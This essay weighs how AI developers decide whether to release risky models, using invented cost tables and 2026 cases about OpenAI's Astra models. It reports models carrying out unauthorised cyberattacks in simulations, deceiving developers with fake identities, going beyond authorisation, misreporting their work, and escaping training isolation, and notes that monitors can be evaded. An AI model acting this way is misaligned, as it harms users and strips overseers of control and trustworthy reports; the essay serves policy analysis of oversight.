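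Suppose a model has advanced cyber functions that can help people both repair and attack computer systems. The company can offer those functions to everyone, only to approved security teams, or to nobody. The figures below are invented and cover one year:

| Option | Benefit of the cyber functions | Chance of a $10 billion attack | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $300 million | 1 in 20 | −$200 million |
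| Approved teams | $240 million | 1 in 500 | $220 million |
| Nobody | None | None added | $0 |

Restricting access removes most of the danger and keeps most of the benefit, because security teams gain the most from the functions. Someone who considered only full release and refusal would refuse and lose that benefit. A supporter of weighing would choose restricted release for its net value. A supporter of the veto would also accept it if the highest acceptable probability of such an attack were 1 in 100, because the remaining risk is 1 in 500.

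The calculation assumes that the restriction works. The chance of an attack might rise if attackers could steal approved accounts or get the public version to help them. If it rose to about 1 in 42, the expected loss would equal the $240 million benefit, and switching off the functions would be as good as restricting them. A company therefore has to test the restriction, including the checks on users.

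Restricted access also creates a fairness problem. A large bank may qualify for the advanced functions while a small hospital doesn't, although both face attacks from people using other tools. If the developer publishes neither its criteria nor the names of approved users, outsiders can't tell whether it selects users for trustworthiness or commercial value.

Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and later offered a version to the public. The company may have applied a veto, releasing the later version because better safeguards had brought the risk below a fixed limit. Or it may have weighed the risks against the benefits, releasing it because the benefits had grown or competitors had caught up. The order of events alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

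### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra began with a preliminary finding in August that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level of cyber capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

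OpenAI hadn't finished its tests, but it stopped any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before deployment. It had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

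A "cannot rule out" standard requires a company to add safeguards unless it can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model has Critical capability. A company that acts only when this is more likely than not would add no safeguards, while a company that has to rule it out would add them. The cautious approach will impose unnecessary controls on some models. That is often reasonable during development, when a few weeks of stricter security do much less harm than the theft of a dangerous model.

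The wording of the threshold also affected the decision. In 2023, OpenAI's definition of Critical included the ability to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model can meet the newer condition without being able to break into everything, so the change made it easier for a model to count as Critical and trigger the strictest controls.

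By early September, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level. It released the model that month with its strongest cyber functions restricted. The framework didn't forbid this outright, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for Critical capability, and to ensure they sufficiently reduced the risk. The decision is closest to a veto with mitigation, since OpenAI limited access to the dangerous functions instead of arguing that Astra's other benefits outweighed their risks.

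Restricting what users can do works better against misuse than against a model that misbehaves on its own. On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model had created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret. The institute still considered the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

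Limiting access to approved security professionals wouldn't remove the risk found in these tests, because an honest user could give the model a legitimate task and the model could still carry out an unauthorised attack. The tests don't measure how often such attacks happen in ordinary use.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day the institute published its findings, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. The model was better than earlier ones at avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult.

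Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. Each fault makes the others worse. A user can correct an assistant that goes too far and admits it, but may never discover the problem if the assistant also misreports its work.

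This looks like a veto, because better persistence didn't make up for worse honesty and obedience. Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model trained to persist may learn to treat a restriction as one more obstacle to overcome. OpenAI therefore seems to weigh the two qualities against each other during training, and to apply a minimum standard for each before release.

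An invented example shows what a weighing rule would have had to account for. Suppose users give the model 100 million tasks a week. The new version completes 2 million more of them than GPT-6 Astra but exceeds its authority in 5,000 more. Release would be justified if an unauthorised action were, on average, less than 400 times as bad as an unfinished task. That might be true if the typical action were reading an extra file, but not if a few of the 5,000 involved breaking into a hospital's computers.

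OpenAI hasn't published the figures for such a calculation, or the minimum standard. Refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra also leaves people using GPT-6 Astra, which is already on the market and has faults of the same kind, so refusal gains only the difference in safety between the two. Jackson reports that the new model was more prone to deception than its predecessors, which suggests there was a difference but doesn't show how large it was.

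For models with High or Critical capability, the 2025 framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. Neither honesty nor obedience is a tracked category, but a developer can argue that such a model is safe by showing that it reliably follows instructions and rarely deceives. The developer can also show that the model isn't capable of causing severe harm by itself. This second argument becomes unavailable as models become more capable, so developers have to rely more on the first. They may then block a strong model for a degree of dishonesty they would have tolerated in a weak one.

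Separate ratings easily miss this interaction. A model's ratings for cyber ability and honesty might each look acceptable, even though a dishonest model with exceptional cyber ability is dangerous. Jain didn't say in the public explanation whether this reasoning lay behind the decision. It is also possible that OpenAI was keeping the promise it made after the GPT-4o update to let behaviour problems block a launch.

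OpenAI made opposite decisions on similar evidence. In April 2025, it gave concerns about behaviour less weight than good results elsewhere, and in September 2026 it gave them more. But the later concerns were based on tests, not just testers' impressions, and a model that can act on a user's computer can do more damage than one that only talks. The difference between the decisions therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had become more cautious.

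### Reviews before a model reaches the public

A company also makes decisions about risk long before a release. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got around its isolation and reached a public chatbot by using a weakness in the system that translates internet addresses. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

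OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes three stages with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next:

1. In research, staff train and test the model in isolated environments without live internet access.
2. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work.
3. In external deployment, it becomes available to other people and organisations.

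At the research stage, OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the internet and the company's messages and code. This access weakens isolation by design, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the surrounding system.

Staged release can reveal faults that are too rare for testing to catch reliably. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks. A test with 2,000 tasks would miss the fault about 82% of the time. If employees then gave the model 50,000 tasks, the fault would probably appear about five times, and the chance of it never appearing would be less than 1%. If the model instead went straight to the public and received 10 million tasks a day, it would take about 1,000 dangerous actions on the first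 day.

This works only if someone notices the five cases. OpenAI's monitors partly depend on a model writing down its reasoning, and a model that leaves out its intention to cheat is harder to catch. If the reviews at all three stages rely on the same kind of monitoring, a model that can evade it may pass all three. Internal deployment can also cause harm, because a model with access to the company's systems could damage them or weaken the safeguards on later models.

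OpenAI has shortened one part of its response to such failures by making it possible to stop further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to do so. In the September incident, however, most of the delay came after the alert. A faster shutdown helps only if someone is ready to order it, so the time taken to decide after an alert matters as much as the speed of the shutdown itself.

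At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the safeguards together are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, not only whether each one passes. It doesn't add up the risks, and the account gives no total that a model must stay below. The account also doesn't explain how a weaker result on one safeguard affects what the company requires of the others. It says that the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" be involved in reviewing these decisions, but not how often they are.

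### What public cases leave out

Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. A company can choose which tests to mention, and its stated reason for a decision may not be the only one. OpenAI, for example, might have had commercial reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, such as high running costs, as well as concerns about safety. Jackson expects some people to dismiss the announcement as publicity, but points out that investors have reacted badly to news of safety problems and that the cancellation came just before the company's annual developer event. Both facts make OpenAI's stated reason more credible, though they don't prove it.

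The missing cases are a bigger problem. Suppose a company overrules worried testers 20 times. In 19 cases, nothing goes wrong and nobody outside the company hears about the disagreement. The 20th ends in an embarrassing withdrawal. Someone who studied only the one public case would conclude that testers' worries are always right, although in this example they were right 5% of the time.

Outsiders may also never learn about a model that a company quietly drops at an early stage, so the best-known refusals to release a model will tend to involve ones that the company had already promised or that journalists had heard about. Most of the decisions described here were OpenAI's, so readers can't tell from them whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would have decided differently with the same test results.

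A better record would include decisions after which nothing went wrong. For each release, companies could log the results that caused concern, the reason for proceeding and what happened in the following months, and let an outside body examine the log. That would make it possible to compare how often blocking rules and weighing each led to mistakes.

### Who should decide

Jackson thinks that OpenAI was probably right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such a decision alone. A company gains customers by having the best model, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Competitors that are behind have even more reason to take risks. Jackson also criticises OpenAI's record, including its weeks-long failure to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson wants governments to assess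 models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but called for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company reached it. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying fault. This matters because OpenAI plans to build later versions from the same base model. An outside assessor could keep some tests secret so that a later version couldn't pass just by learning them.

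Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect a manufacturer to sell. The comparison is a persuasive argument against releasing the model, but regulators have agreed methods for testing brakes, while OpenAI hasn't published the standard that the model failed. Baronchelli acknowledged that the available information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

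Others want companies to keep making release decisions. CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former adviser to President Trump on AI, said AI companies should manage safety risks themselves and warned that concern was turning into panic. The best argument for this view is that developers know their models best and can act within hours. A government agency might lack the necessary experts. It would also have an incentive to be cautious, because the public would blame it for a disaster it allowed but would rarely notice a useful medical model it delayed.

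The dispute is easier to settle if different parties set the limit, measure the model and make the release decision. A government could set the limit on acceptable risk, since that choice is made on behalf of people who never agreed to bear the risk. Independent assessors could measure the model. The company would then be free to decide whether and how to release any model that passed. This arrangement would still use the company's technical knowledge, but the company would not choose how much risk everyone else should accept.

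In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. In November it gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

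As ITPro describes them, these agreements cover access and reporting, not approval. The assessors can tell OpenAI and the public that a model is dangerous, but OpenAI still decides what to do about it. Publishing the findings puts some pressure on OpenAI, especially now that California has sued the company, alleging that it puts growth ahead of safety. But publication is weaker than a veto, and an assessor that hopes to keep its access may hesitate to publish its findings in full.
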